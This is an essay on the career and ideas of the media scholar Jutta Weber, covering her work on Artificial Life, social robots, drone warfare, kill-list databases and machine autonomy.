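# Jutta Weber: her career and her work on technoscience, robots and war

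## Who is Jutta Weber, and how did a philosopher come to a chair in media studies?

Jutta Weber is a German philosopher and scholar of science and technology studies who has been a professor in the media studies department at Paderborn University since 2011. She writes about robots, databases, drones and artificial intelligence. In a self-description for Speakerinnen, a German directory of women speakers, she says she studies "how and for whom the non/human actors work", where "non/human" covers both people and machines.

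Readers outside her field mostly know Weber from debates about military AI. She and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman wrote a chapter on machine autonomy for a 2016 volume about autonomous weapons. That year she also published an article on the databases behind American kill lists, the lists of people the government has approved for targeted killing. She belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of scholars that seeks limits on robot weapons. She has also led MEHUCO ("Meaningful Human Control"), a German research network on autonomous weapons, according to Re-Imagine Europe's *Jutta Weber*.

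Jutta Weber is a philosopher and an expert on weapons, which is an unusual background for a professor of media studies. She holds the chair partly because German universities do not treat her field as a subject of its own.

### The field and its terms

That field is science and technology studies (STS), the study of how people make scientific knowledge and technology, and of how these and society shape each other. An STS scholar studying a care robot would ask which patients the engineers had in mind when they designed it, and how a nursing home has to change its daily routine before the robot can work there.

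Much of Weber's writing relies on the concept of technoscience, which means science and technology seen as one practice, in which knowing a thing is inseparable from building or altering it. In robotics, for example, a researcher who wants to find out how a machine could learn to grasp a cup builds a machine and lets it try, and the machine itself is a large part of the finding. This kind of work fits poorly with the older picture, in which scientists discover how nature works and engineers then apply the discovery.

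Feminist technoscience studies is the branch of STS that examines how gender and power enter the making of science and machines, and who gains or loses as a result. Weber gave students at the Technical University of Braunschweig an example of this work in an October 2010 lecture on new airport security technology. Fürst and Wedl (2019) describe the lecture in *4. Tätigkeitsbericht*, their activity report for the Braunschweig Centre for Gender Studies. Weber's title used two names for the technology, "virtual strip search" and "security scanner", and she examined its introduction from the perspective of gender, diversity and disability. These perspectives matter because a scanner that images the body through clothing may expose a prosthesis, or a body that does not match the sex in a passport. Most other passengers are only delayed by a few seconds.

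Editors of reference works have asked Weber to explain these ideas. Paderborn University's list of her publications has 136 items, including an entry on technoscience in the German *Enzyklopädie Philosophie* (2010) and an introduction to feminist STS in a German reader on the field (2017).

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it. A drone that finds and strikes its own target is one example, but a remotely piloted drone is not, because its pilot decides when to fire.

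### Training, and a career across departments

The fullest record of her education and posts is *Jutta Weber*, a page on the website of thealit, a women's culture laboratory in Bremen. It lists a master's degree in philosophy and political science from Tübingen in 1994 and a doctorate from Bremen in 2001, both with distinction. Her thesis, published as a book in 2003, compared concepts of nature in philosophy, science studies and artificial intelligence, so she worked on AI from the start, well before she studied weapons.

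On the same page, Weber explains that she trained in philosophy but turned to STS very early, working mainly on AI, robotics and gender studies. Because STS is not a separate discipline in Germany or many other European countries, she says, she worked in whatever discipline let her follow those interests. The list shows that she worked in history of science and technology at Braunschweig, philosophy of science in Vienna, computer science at Aachen and gender research at Uppsala before taking the media chair.

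Her explanation doesn't cover why she moved so often. According to the list, she was at nine institutions between 2004 and her move to Paderborn in 2011, sometimes at two or three in the same year. Short-term funding must be part of the reason. It clearly was in Braunschweig, at least, where a Lower Saxony state programme paid for her first guest professorship and the technical university paid for the next from student fees.

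Weber's year at a Swedish centre for gender research appears to have been at Uppsala, although the thealit list can be misread as placing it in Aachen. The list's layout has run together, so each institution's name, which belongs to the posts below it, looks like the end of the previous entry. Uppsala University's *History of the Centre for Gender Research* supports the Uppsala reading. The centre won "centre of excellence" funding in 2006 for a programme on the boundaries between nature and culture, which is close to the subject of Weber's thesis. The dates also fit. Wedl (2019), in *3. Tätigkeitsbericht*, the Braunschweig centre's previous activity report, lists Weber there from the summer term of 2008 to the winter term of 2008/09 and again from February 2010, leaving a gap that a stay at Uppsala in 2009 and 2010 would fill.

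Sources outside the list give some support for several other posts. Short biographies at Re-Imagine Europe and at the Berlin digital culture festival transmediale (transmediale's *Jutta Weber*) name Uppsala, Vienna and Twente, and the Speakerinnen page adds Freiburg, though none of them gives dates. An older biography, thealit's *Jutta Weber*, introduces her as guest professor at Duisburg-Essen and gives an email address at the University of Vienna. In 2011 she published a chapter in *Science in the Context of Application*, which shares its name with the Bielefeld research group she says she belonged to.

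Most of this presumably comes from Weber herself. It shows that she has described her career consistently, but an employer's own record is stronger evidence. Only Braunschweig and Paderborn have such a record. In the table, "thealit" in the last column means that the thealit list is the only source for that post.

| Years | Institution | Post | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2004 | Technical University of Braunschweig | Senior researcher, history of science and technology | thealit |
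| 2004–2006 | University of Vienna | Senior researcher, philosophy of science | E-mail address on the older thealit page |
| 2005 | Lancaster University | Senior research fellow, Centre for Science Studies, at Lucy Suchman's invitation | thealit; later joint work with Suchman |
| 2005 | University of Freiburg | Visiting professor, computer science and society | Speakerinnen, undated |
| 2006–2007 | University of Duisburg-Essen | Visiting professor, interdisciplinary studies | Older thealit page |
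| 2006–2007 | Bielefeld University | Member of an international research group | Chapter in the volume of the same name |
| 2008–2009 | Braunschweig Centre for Gender Studies | Guest professor | The centre's report |
| 2009–2010 | Uppsala University | Visiting research professor, gender research | Three short biographies, undated |
| 2010–2011 | Braunschweig Centre for Gender Studies | Guest professor | The centre's report |
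| 2011– | Paderborn University | Professor, media studies | University pages |
| 2015 | University of Twente | Visiting professor, philosophy | Three short biographies, undated |
| 2016 | University of Vienna | Visiting professor, STS | Three short biographies, undated |
| 2018 | University of Applied Arts Vienna | Visiting professor, cross-disciplinary studies | thealit |

The table omits four entries in the thealit list. According to the list, in 2000 Weber was teaching assistant to Cheris Kramarae of the University of Oregon at the International Women's University, apparently in Hamburg. The two wrote a chapter together fifteen years later, so at least the connection is real. The list also includes a research contract at Naples from 2005 to 2008 with ETHICBOTS, a European project on the ethics of robots. This entry is likely correct, because in 2009 Weber contributed to a book co-edited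 by the project's leader, Guglielmo Tamburrini.

The other two appointments on the list are less well supported, because none of the shorter biographies mentions them. They are a research fellowship at the California Institute of Technology in 2002, at the invitation of the historian of science Evelyn Fox Keller, and a senior lectureship in computer science at RWTH Aachen in 2007 and 2008. The Aachen post would matter more, because it would be the clearest case of a computer science department employing a philosopher, but her claim to have worked among computer scientists has other support. Wedl reports that she taught in the computer science department of Ostfalia, a university of applied sciences near Braunschweig, and helped to organise an international week there.

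### Braunschweig and the turn to media

The Braunschweig years are the best documented part of Weber's career before Paderborn, and they explain much of how she came to her chair there. Braunschweig's Centre for Gender Studies belongs jointly to the technical university, Ostfalia and the city's art school. Her first guest professorship was titled "Interdisciplinarity, Technoscience and Gender", and according to Wedl she was the first guest professor to teach equally at all three institutions.

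In the summer of 2008 Weber had three quite different audiences. She taught the philosophy of science and technology at the technical university, robotics at Ostfalia, and the visual strategies of technoscience at the art school. The following winter, two and a half years before she went to Paderborn, she was already teaching both military robotics at Ostfalia and a course at the art school on the "control society" in media theory and science fiction. "Control society" is the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's term for societies that steer people through constant monitoring.

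That winter she also ran a seminar with a computer scientist, an industrial designer and a historian of pharmacy, and the four repeated it two years later. Students of design, computer science and the humanities had to invent a game for a platform of small robots and document how they managed to work together, which made the seminar a practical exercise in STS. It won one of the prizes in a Lower Saxony competition for multimedia teaching, which had drawn 27 entries.

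Her second guest professorship, "Technology, Culture and Gender Studies", began in February 2010. She now taught more about surveillance and security. One course covered biometrics and other monitoring techniques after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and another covered "smart" security cameras and the television series *24*. A third, "Colourful brains, dancing robots and the camera as a weapon", was about the media strategies of technoscience. On 1 July 2010, the weekly *Die Zeit* published an interview with her about digital machinery of war.

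The step to media studies is probably least surprising here. A brain scan in bright colours or a film of a dancing robot is both a scientific product and a piece of publicity, and one can study it as either. A drone's camera is part of a weapon, but one can also see it as a medium. Weber could teach media without giving up technoscience because she had been treating images, films and sensors as part of it for some time.

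The university had planned the second guest professorship for two years, but it lasted fourteen months. In the summer term of 2011, Weber interrupted it to stand in for a vacant chair at Paderborn, and she was then formally offered that chair. Fürst and Wedl still count her departure as a success for the Braunschweig centre, although the centre had to cancel a lecture series with eight international speakers for which she had already secured funding.

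### One chair with three names

Weber holds a chair in media studies with a focus on media sociology. Fürst and Wedl give its full German name, *Medienwissenschaft mit Schwerpunkt Mediensoziologie*. ICRAC and transmediale shorten this to media studies, and thealit shortens it to media sociology. Re-Imagine Europe and Speakerinnen call the same chair "media, culture & society".

Within the university, the chair is named after its focus, media sociology. Paderborn University's institute staff list, *Personen am Institut für Medienwissenschaften*, has a secretary for the "Professur Mediensoziologie", and a faculty notice of August 2023 puts Weber under the same heading. "Media, culture & society" looks like her own freer English version, since she uses it when she writes about herself on Speakerinnen. It is arguably the best description of the three, because "media sociology" suggests research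 on newspapers and their audiences, and she has published little about that.

She is still a professor at the institute. According to its staff list, she has a research semester, free of regular teaching, in the summer. Her page at Paderborn University lists a weekly office hour and four current courses, including one on drone wars and how people picture them, one in which students take media apart, and "The Feminist Art of Walking", on who owns public space.

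## What did she argue about nature, robots and gender?

Weber came to study robots through a dispute over nature in feminist theory. Her 1997 discussion piece *Sprechen, wovon sich nicht sprechen läßt?* ("Speaking of what one cannot speak of?") opens with a dilemma taken from the literary scholar Alice Jardine. If feminists reject the view that "woman" is a product of culture, they end up defining women by their anatomy, but if they accept it, they risk losing women as a group that can act in politics. Weber wrote that feminists had argued over this for more than fifteen years without resolving it.

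In her doctoral thesis, *Umkämpfte Bedeutungen* ("Contested Meanings"), Weber (2001) took the problem beyond gender and compared how the concept of nature had changed among theorists and among engineers. The theorists included the philosopher Jacques Derrida, the sociologist Niklas Luhmann and Bruno Latour, one of the founders of STS. In different ways, they had stopped treating nature as a fixed foundation for knowledge. The engineers worked in robotics and in Artificial Life, a field that tries to build the basic properties of living things into software and machines.

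Weber found that engineers no longer treated nature as something solid. They redescribed organisms as information that could move from one material to another, then took this information to be what nature had consisted of all along. She concluded that technoscience had done at least as much as constructivist philosophy to undo the old concept of nature.

Showing that nature is a construction does not challenge engineers who rebuild organisms as code, though critics of science may think it does. Weber feared that these critics were unintentionally supporting the engineers' picture of nature. She wanted a concept of nature without fixed essences or sentimentality, but one that did not deny nature outright or turn everything into a human product.

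Christof Potthof's *Rezension* (2004), a short review in a German bulletin on genetics and ethics, quotes the book's aim as working out only "some foundations" for such a concept. Potthof also warns that the book is not light reading.

### Life without matter

The computer scientist Christopher Langton organised the first Artificial Life conference at Los Alamos in 1987. Weber interviewed researchers in the field for a project at Braunschweig. Some of them used the field's methods but avoided the name "Artificial Life". In *Artificial Life-Forschung und neuere Robotik*, Weber (2003) suspects that the name sounded too much like science fiction to them.

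Her fullest account of the field is *Die Produktion des Unerwarteten* ("The Production of the Unexpected"), a chapter from 2005. It uses the example of Boids, Craig Reynolds's computer simulation of a flock of birds. Each simulated bird follows three rules: it matches its neighbours' speed, keeps a minimum distance from every other object, and moves towards the middle of the flock. A flock forms even though no program steers it as a whole. Researchers call this emergence, meaning that something new appears at a higher level that nobody could have deduced from the parts.

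Langton granted that a boid is not a bird, but he held that the flocking was the same process in both. More generally, he held that life is a property of form, not matter. If so, life could exist in a computer just as it does in a cell.

Weber objects that Langton's division is very old. Western thinkers since Aristotle have described an active form that shapes passive matter, and have often called the form male and the matter female. She also notices that metabolism was disappearing from definitions of life, and suspects this is because computers don't have one. If so, the argument is close to circular, because researchers trim the definition to suit computers and then find that computers meet it.

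She also criticizes some researchers for treating the simplifications they used in simulations as facts about the world. She accepts that simulating life requires simplifying it. But these researchers concluded that life itself runs on a few simple rules, and a few of them believed that such rules underlie the entire universe.

This last objection is the strongest, and Boids supports it. Reynolds's first run produced odd flocking that nobody sees in nature, and he had to improve the program before it convinced people. A likeness that a programmer has tuned by eye is poor evidence that birds follow the same rules. The point about gender is weaker. Weber can show that philosophers have often treated matter as female, but this doesn't establish that the habit affects what a programmer does.

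She also asks why people find the computer a plausible model of a living body. She recounts that when Descartes claimed animals were automata, Queen Christina of Sweden pointed to a clock and told him to make sure it had offspring. Computers don't have offspring either, but Weber argues that people mistake their flexibility for a kind of liveliness. A clock does one job, while a computer can carry out any procedure that someone can write as an algorithm.

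### Putting the unpredictable to work

In the same years, roboticists were becoming interested in matter again. Engineers had long built robots as computers with cameras and sensors attached. These robots turned what they sensed into symbols, calculated a plan and then acted. This method was slow and worked only in small, fixed settings such as factories. In more complex surroundings, robots of the 1990s still struggled to avoid obstacles or climb stairs.

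Rodney Brooks, who led the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), called for robots that could cope with tasks nobody had explicitly programmed. His slogan was "fast, cheap and out of control". In a method Weber calls tinkering, engineers in this newer school combined simple components, let the robot interact with its surroundings, and watched what behaviour emerged.

From this Weber draws her best-known claim about technoscience, that newer robotics exploits unpredictability instead of removing it. Engineers of the older school treated unexpected behaviour as a fault, but the newer roboticists want some of it because it may include a solution they would not have designed themselves. They cannot predict what will emerge, but they can set up the conditions for it, estimate probabilities and reconstruct afterwards how it came about. In a commercial example Weber gives,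 British Telecom hoped this approach would produce software that could manage increasingly complex telephone networks.

So in her account, control continues in a looser form. She was still writing about this idea in 2011. Paderborn University's publication list includes two chapters from that year, one with "Exploiting the Unpredictable" in its title and another, in German, about the "controlled simulation of uncontrollability".

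Engineers rediscovered the body at this point partly because the older approach had failed at simple tasks. A body can also reduce the computation a robot needs. Rolf Pfeifer, who led the AI laboratory in Zurich, argued that a robot's expressions are easier to control if its facial tissue has the right elasticity. Weber also suggests, more speculatively, that scientists let a new factor into their research once they expect to be able to compute it. Interest in emergence had grown in the 1970s alongside parallel computers, she says, and interest in bodies was now growing alongside promises of DNA and quantum computing. US funding for such work rose from $1 million in 1995 to $30 million in 2002.

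Weber presents this idea as an impression, and the two coincidences in time only weakly support it. She has better evidence that engineers adopted only part of the meaning of "body". The roboticists Tom Quick and Kerstin Dautenhahn defined embodiment as the potential for a system and its environment to disturb each other. They wanted a measurable definition, and they saw it as an advantage that theirs freed embodiment from material constraints. Weber finds it slightly absurd to define embodiment without the material.

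### Haraway's influence, and a doubt about it

Weber relies most on Donna Haraway, an American historian of science. Potthof notes Haraway's central place in the thesis, and Weber has kept writing about her, from a journal article in 1998 to a handbook entry in 2020. According to Weber, Haraway insists that the concept of nature still has political effects and wants a concept that allows for openness. Haraway also asks researchers to treat what they study as an actor and to admit that they always see it from a particular position.

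Weber worries that robotics had begun to resemble Haraway's ideas. Haraway describes the body as a network, always under construction and without a fixed identity. The roboticists' ideal body is also open and constantly changing, and Weber points out that the same is true of the flexible person in neoliberal economics. Haraway wants objects of knowledge to be active, and a robot that learns and develops by itself is a very active one. The old division between a sovereign researcher and a passive object could therefore break down in a robotics laboratory without any gain for feminism.

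Weber gives some weight to Haraway's reply, which is that a critical account of the body insists that bodies are vulnerable. Many Artificial Life enthusiasts, by contrast, dreamed of escaping vulnerability by moving the mind into durable silicon. Weber is surprised that anyone who struggles with a computer every day could think it sturdier than a body. She suggests that Haraway's view of knowledge "perhaps" points in the right direction, but she never says exactly how the two kinds of openness differ. Her argument does establish the narrower point that readers can no longer tell from words like "open" and "flexible" whether a theory is critical of technoscience or fits comfortably within it.

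### Helpless machines and their carers

Her work on social robots starts from the same overlap between feminist and engineering vocabulary. *Helpless machines and true loving care givers* (Weber, 2005) looks at robot pets and at robots for care, entertainment and education. Their makers wanted them to have emotions, hold a dialogue, learn and develop a personality. To achieve this, roboticists often modelled the interaction between person and robot on that between a caregiver and an infant.

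Kismet, a robotic head from MIT, is a clear example, and its designers explain their choice in *Schmoozing with Robots*. They were far from building a machine that could communicate like an adult. Infants can't either, but they learn to because adults treat them as social beings from the start. Parents read wishes and intentions into movements that may be accidental, so consistently that the child gradually learns what its actions mean to others. The designers hoped a robot with an infant's abilities could learn in roughly the same way.

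As part of this plan, the designers gave Kismet a cute face to trigger what the ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt called the "baby scheme", a tendency to care for almost anything that looks like an infant. People who respond to it exaggerate their tone of voice and facial expressions, which makes both easier for the robot to perceive. Kismet was also meant to respond in ways that kept the exchange from becoming too intense or too dull, much as a baby cries or turns away when it has had enough.

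Weber observes that emotion and sociality are central to social robotics and also important in feminist critiques of technology. She therefore asks how such a critique could apply to social robots. Critics have to examine which version of feeling and social life engineers build into these machines, since they cannot fault the engineers for ignoring feelings.

Her argument about embodiment suggests looking for what engineers drop when they make a concept computable. Kismet's designers represent every facial expression as a point on three scales: how aroused the robot is, how positive its state is, and how open its posture is. This gives the robot a wide range of expressions, but it leaves out what an emotion is about and the history between the robot and the person interacting with it.

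The title of her article also points to the division of labour between a helpless machine and a loving carer. Kismet's designers say they want people "to modify their own behavior to play the role of the caregiver". The user therefore does much of the adapting and supplies most of the meaning. Societies have mostly given this kind of work to women. The designers write that mothers seem "instinctually biased" towards it, and so build a social arrangement into the design as if it were a biological fact.

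This criticism is strengthened by research the designers themselves cite, in which people, including computer experts, were polite to ordinary computers and careful not to hurt their "feelings". If people already behave socially towards a machine without a face, a robot doesn't need a baby's face to make them do so. The face probably does more to make people patient with a machine that can do very little.

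Still, the designers have a practical point. A robot that learns from people needs people willing to teach it, and infancy is an obvious model for how a beginner gets such help. Whether Kismet reinforced anyone's ideas about women is an empirical question that the designers' test could not answer. They asked fifteen people, mostly middle-aged women, to name the robot's expressions from pictures on a website.

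Weber also wrote a chapter on "de-gendering strategies" for social robots and emotional software with Corinna Bath, her co-author on several works about gender and computing. Feminist ideas have since gained recognition within robotics. In March 2023, a paper titled "Feminist Human-Robot Interaction" won a best paper award at the field's international conference, as its lead author, Winkle, reports in *More than "Skin Deep"*.

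### Is technoscience a new epoch?

If engineers now cultivate the unexpected and build what they study, science may have entered a new period. The Belgian philosopher Gilbert Hottois introduced the word "technoscience", and Latour and Haraway made it popular, but none of them meant that technoscience had recently replaced science. Weber was more drawn to the idea of such a break. The title of her 2006 handbook chapter, "From Science and Technology to Feminist Technoscience", suggests a shift from two subjects to one. A US anthology on women and science reprinted the chapter in 2015.

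In *Making worlds*, Weber (2010) lists possible evidence for a break: a new kind of technical rationality, the merging of everyday life, culture and technoscience, and the way technoscience is changing what race, class and gender mean. She also includes the "New World Order Inc.", Haraway's phrase for a global order in which science and business are hard to separate.

Weber admits, however, that it is difficult to prove that a new epoch has begun. She asks instead from what standpoint a person comes to see a break at all. This retreat is reasonable, because her detailed evidence comes mainly from Artificial Life and robotics, and two young fields can't show that science as a whole has changed.

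### Advice on robots, and data-driven AI

Weber's work on robots also led her into policy. In 2006 she co-edited an issue of the *International Review of Information Ethics* on ethics in robotics. In 2007 she published the paper "Ethical Regulations on Robotics in Europe" with Michael Nagenborg, Rafael Capurro and Christoph Pingel. An anthology on machine ethics reprinted it in 2016.

In 2008 Weber and her colleagues on the robot ethics project ETHICBOTS produced a volume of case studies and then a set of recommendations for European Union policy and regulation. The recommendations covered robotics, bionics (which joins machines to living bodies) and software agents (which have no physical body). In 2009 Weber published a chapter of her own with ethical recommendations on robots in care.

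Weber returned to AI in general in *AI in the age of technoscience* (Weber and Prietl, 2021), written with Bianca Prietl. They divide the history of AI into three approaches. Symbolic AI works with explicit rules and symbols, connectionist AI uses networks loosely modelled on the brain, and data-driven AI finds patterns in large collections of data. Weber and Prietl examine what each approach assumes about knowledge and the world, much as Weber had earlier asked what Artificial Life researchers assumed about living things.

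Weber and Prietl argue that AI programs are far from neutral, citing racist risk assessment tools in US criminal justice, sexist recruiting software and digital assistants full of stereotypes. They examine assumptions that usually go unstated, and they want to help make different kinds of AI possible. An engineer could accept every example and still blame poor data or careless design, which can be fixed. Weber and Prietl's case is most convincing for systems that learn from past decisions. If a company has mostly hired men, software trained on an accurate record of its hiring will still learn to prefer them.

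## What does she argue about drones, kill lists and machine autonomy?

Weber was still writing about robots in care when she took up military robots. In 2009 she published "Robotic Warfare, Human Rights & the Rhetorics of Ethical Machines" in a book on robot ethics. That year she also offered the weekly *Die Zeit* an article about drones, which it turned down at short notice. In her later account, which Graef quotes in *Rezo, Ramstein und Drohnentötungen im Jemen*, she says that nobody in Europe or the United States was talking about drones yet, and that the editors told her their readers had no interest in such dark subjects. This exaggerates the silence, since Peter W. Singer's *Wired for War* had come out in the US that January. But Weber was early, and *Die Zeit* interviewed her about digital warfare a year later.

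### Could a robot obey the laws of war better than a soldier?

The US Army Research Office backed a programme under the American roboticist Ronald Arkin to develop the "ethical machines" of her title. According to *Mors Ex Machina*, a critical study of the programme, it aimed to make military robots keep to ethical codes.

Arkin's argument starts from the fact that fear, anger and the wish for revenge lead some soldiers to kill civilians or prisoners. A robot feels none of these, and it can hold its fire for longer because nobody dies if the enemy destroys it. Arkin therefore proposed writing the laws of war into software that would block any shot that broke them. The robot would only have to follow these laws at least as well as soldiers do, and Arkin thought it could commit fewer war crimes. He also acknowledged that it was unclear who would answer for a robot's war crime, and that governments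 might go to war more readily if they risked fewer of their own soldiers.

Weber distrusts the promise of a cleaner war because of how people use it. In a journal editorial, Krasmann and Weber (2015) cite her 2009 chapter for the point that the promise of precision follows its own logic. Once people believe that drones are precise, the belief becomes an argument for bombing crowded cities such as Gaza City or Damascus. Even a truly precise weapon could then kill more civilians overall. If it halves civilian deaths per strike, but governments order three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths rise by half.

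In *Armchair Warfare ‘on Terrorism’* (2010), Weber contrasts the claim by some Western forces and the CIA that military robots saved their own people's lives with the growing number of dead civilians that non-governmental organisations pointed to. She asks whether drones and targeted killing are weakening international humanitarian law, which limits what armies may do in war. The phrase "strategic violations" in her subtitle suggests she suspected that they were. Arkin's software would be little help here, because it could block a shot that broke one of its rules but could not stop a government that had decided to kill someone in a country with which it was not at war.

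Recognising civilians is also a problem, because many fighters wear no uniform and whether someone is a legitimate target can depend on what that person is doing at the time. A robot that cannot tell who is a civilian cannot follow a rule against shooting civilians, however carefully an engineer has written it. Lucy Suchman, Weber's later co-author, raised this problem at a United Nations meeting of experts in Geneva. In *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, Suchman (2016) treats understanding the situation as a necessary condition for lawful autonomy.

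This is a better reply to Arkin than the civilian death toll. The drones of 2009 and 2010 had human pilots, so their record doesn't show how a robot running Arkin's software would behave. He could even cite the pilots' mistakes as support for his argument.

The death toll also has to be compared with that of the alternatives. Statman (2014), in *Drones, Robots and the Ethics of War*, asks whether there is sound evidence that drones endanger civilians more than other weapons do, and suggests that drones could be moral progress. If the alternative to a drone strike is a ground invasion or a heavier bomb, he may well be right. Weber objects that the alternative may be no attack at all. Their disagreement depends largely on how many strikes would have taken place without drones, which neither of them can observe.

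Weber's 2011 essay "Vorratsbomben im Himmel" (roughly "Bombs in reserve in the sky"), reprinted in Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *High-Tech-Kriege* in 2013, describes how precision strikes work in practice. She writes that drone crews in the United States ask the command centre for a "bug splat", a simulation of the missile's effect at the target, before they fire. No other type of weapon came with this service. US authorities also used the term for the successful killing of suspected militants. The simulation is a real precaution, but it estimates only how far the blast will reach, not whether the people below are militants.

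Armies have since begun using a version of Arkin's idea in war. Weber (2024), in *»Eine sorgfältig konstruierte Maschine der Gewalt«* ("A Carefully Constructed Machine of Violence"), reports that users such as the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) say AI also checks targets against international law, and that military lawyers then review them. She suspects the lawyers often have very little time for this, given the number of targets. In her view, critics had wanted to bring this technology under control, and armies now present it as an ethical instrument.

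### How civilians disappear from the count

"Categorizing Life and Death: The Unmaking of Civilians in US Robot Wars" (2015), which Weber wrote with the communication scholar Cheris Kramarae, appeared in a book about the work of Susan Leigh Star, a sociologist who studied how categories that look merely administrative shape people's lives. "Civilian" is such a category. Under the laws of war, an attacker who is unsure whether someone is a civilian should assume that they are.

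The US drone programme in effect reversed this assumption. Officials under President Barack Obama reportedly counted any man of military age in a strike zone as a combatant unless later intelligence cleared him. This method allows a government to report fewer civilian deaths without killing fewer people. For some strikes, analysts chose targets by their patterns of behaviour, partly from phone data, without needing to know their names. E-International Relations' *Death by Data* describes a preacher in Yemen who died in a drone strike after speaking out against al-Qaeda.

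In 2017 Weber, Suchman and Karolina Follis edited a journal issue on tracking and targeting. It included *Seeing and Unmaking Civilians in Afghanistan* (Wilke, 2017), an article about a NATO air strike near Kunduz. Wilke writes that on 4 September 2009 the strike hit people who had gathered around two stolen fuel trucks. Reported death tolls range from 50 to 179, and reported civilian deaths from zero to 113.

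German troops ordered the Kunduz strike and American pilots carried it out in F-15E jets, so an army can strip people of their civilian status without using robots. Drones probably make this routine, since they allow an army to watch and strike for years in places where it has nobody on the ground to check who died.

### Why kill lists grow

Weber's article "Keep Adding" (2016) is about the "disposition matrix", a database of terrorism suspects that the Obama administration set up. The title seems to come from a *Washington Post* headline of October 2012, which said that the US intended to "keep adding names to kill lists".

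The outline of the programme is public. The government merged separate lists from the CIA and the military. In a passage that Weber quotes, the geographers Ian Shaw and Majed Akhter describe electronic folders on suspects around the world. The matrix matched each name with the drones or special forces needed to kill or capture that person. With it, control of the lists moved to the White House. Donald Trump abolished the matrix and returned authority over targeted killing to the military. Joe Biden later restored the matrix in modified form.

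Much less is public about how software helps to choose the names. Weber reconstructs this from what is known about intelligence databases and from leaked documents on Skynet, a National Security Agency surveillance programme.

In her account, agencies first collect whatever they can, including phone records, locations, emails, video and social media posts. They store it in a NoSQL database. An older type of database has fixed columns, so someone must decide in advance what to record. A NoSQL database accepts data in almost any form, which lets an agency collect first and look for a use later.

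Analysts then search the data for links. The more often a person is in contact with a suspect, the more suspicious that person looks, even if the two are relatives or friends. Searches often go two or three steps out, to the contacts of contacts. Weber's example in her 2025 essay *Kriegsmatrix* ("War Matrix") is a suspect's godfather. She compares the process to a snowball, since each new suspect brings in more contacts.

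This method comes from social network analysis, which sociologists developed in the early twentieth century to map relationships. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, critics accused US officials of having failed to "connect the dots", and the method seemed to offer a way to do it. In *Targeting from a Distance*, Mayer and Weber (2021) find that it is central to how the military talks about precision and "high value" targets.

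Its supporters credit it with the capture of Saddam Hussein, but the soldiers in that search knew whom they were looking for. Finding unknown people who might become terrorists is much harder, because governments don't agree on what terrorism is and nobody has an exact profile of a terrorist. Weber quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who warned in 2006 that data mining for terrorist plots would always be imprecise for this reason.

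Weber gives two reasons why such lists grow. Analysts fear missing an attacker, so they set very wide search criteria. The method also yields more results as the data increase, because there is more to correlate. Ten times as many records give about a hundred times as many pairs to compare, and some of those pairs will match by chance. Weber adds in a 2016 conference paper, *'Find, Fix, Finish'*, that human and machine decisions become so entangled that it is hard to trace how anyone became a target.

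She connects this to the tinkering she had found in robotics, where engineers try out combinations and keep what works. Engineers know an attempt has failed when the robot falls over, but an analyst may never learn that a kill list includes an innocent person, especially if that person has been killed and counted as a combatant.

In Weber's interpretation, the method itself makes the lists grow. She accepts that politicians also drive the process, but she calls error a built-in mechanism of the software's "optimisation". This goes too far, because analysts can tighten a search so that it finds fewer people, though they will then miss some real suspects. They prefer a loose search because the public will blame them for an attack they missed, and this pressure would also lengthen a list kept on paper. Software makes it much easier to give in to the pressure. To show that software does more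 than this, Weber would need records of how and why each name was added, which the government keeps secret.

### From the disposition matrix to Gaza

Weber writes that she felt déjà vu when she read the journalist Yuval Abraham's reports on Israeli targeting in Gaza. Abraham relied largely on anonymous sources. According to Weber, a system whose name translates as "Gospel" sometimes produced 50 targets a day, as many as human analysts had found in a year. Another, Lavender, marked 37,000 of Gaza's roughly two million people as militants. The sources said soldiers treated its results like human decisions despite knowing about ten per cent were wrong.

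If a tenth of those 37,000 people were not militants, Lavender marked about 3,700 people by mistake. The ten per cent must refer to the people on the list, because wrongly marking a tenth of all the non-militants in Gaza would have produced a list of almost 200,000 names. *Kriegsmatrix* gives the total as 47,000, which would mean 4,700 mistakes, but this is probably a slip, since Weber cites the same article by Abraham for it.

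The IDF denies the central claim, saying that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts who is one, and that its information systems are only tools for analysts. Weber finds this hard to believe because the IDF has announced that it is cooperating with Palantir, an American data analysis company. That is weak evidence, since the cooperation doesn't show what Lavender does. She argues more convincingly that even a simple database of militants needs criteria for who counts as one, and that vague criteria will put innocent people in it.

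Weber also uses figures from the Terrorist Screening Database, an FBI watchlist that fed into the disposition matrix. It has doubled in six years to about two million people. Tens of thousands have complained to the US government about being on it, and 98 per cent of them turned out to be false positives. That figure covers only people who complained, who had been flagged because their names resembled others in the database, so it isn't an error rate for the whole list. It shows how easily a watchlist can harm bystanders, but it provides little evidence about data mining.

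Weber traces this kind of targeting back to the Vietnam War. US patrols collected information on villagers, and IBM mainframes sorted it to predict insurgent activity and produce kill lists. In a project called Igloo White, the military planted sensors along an infiltration route, and aircraft relayed their signals to a centre in Thailand, which picked targets for air strikes. Weber sees the same way of thinking continuing through to Lavender, with the enemy reduced to a technical signature. The comparison helps counter companies that advertise AI as a brand-new miracle weapon. But it understates the changes, because a sensor in the jungle could not search the phone records of a whole population.

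### What "autonomy" means in a machine

The disposition matrix left the final decision to people, at least formally. Weapons that can attack without a human decision raise the question of what it means to call a machine autonomous, which Suchman and Weber discuss in "Human–machine autonomies". The chapter appears in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a 2016 volume edited by Bhuta, Beck and colleagues. It is in the part on the meanings of autonomy, after chapters on human supervision of weapons and on responsibility.

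Philosophers usually use "autonomy" in Immanuel Kant's sense, in which a free and self-aware person acts on principles they have chosen. Thinkers from Karl Marx to Judith Butler have questioned whether anyone is that independent, but law and ethics still largely depend on the idea.

Engineers inherited a different meaning of autonomy from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback that developed in the 1940s. For cyberneticists, a machine behaved purposefully if it corrected its own course towards a goal. Their standard example was a torpedo that homes in on a ship by repeatedly measuring how far its direction is off and turning to reduce the error. Later roboticists such as Rodney Brooks built machines that coped with far messier surroundings and behaved in ways their designers had not planned. People still choose the goals of such a machine and the categories it works with, even though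 it can look as if it has a will of its own.

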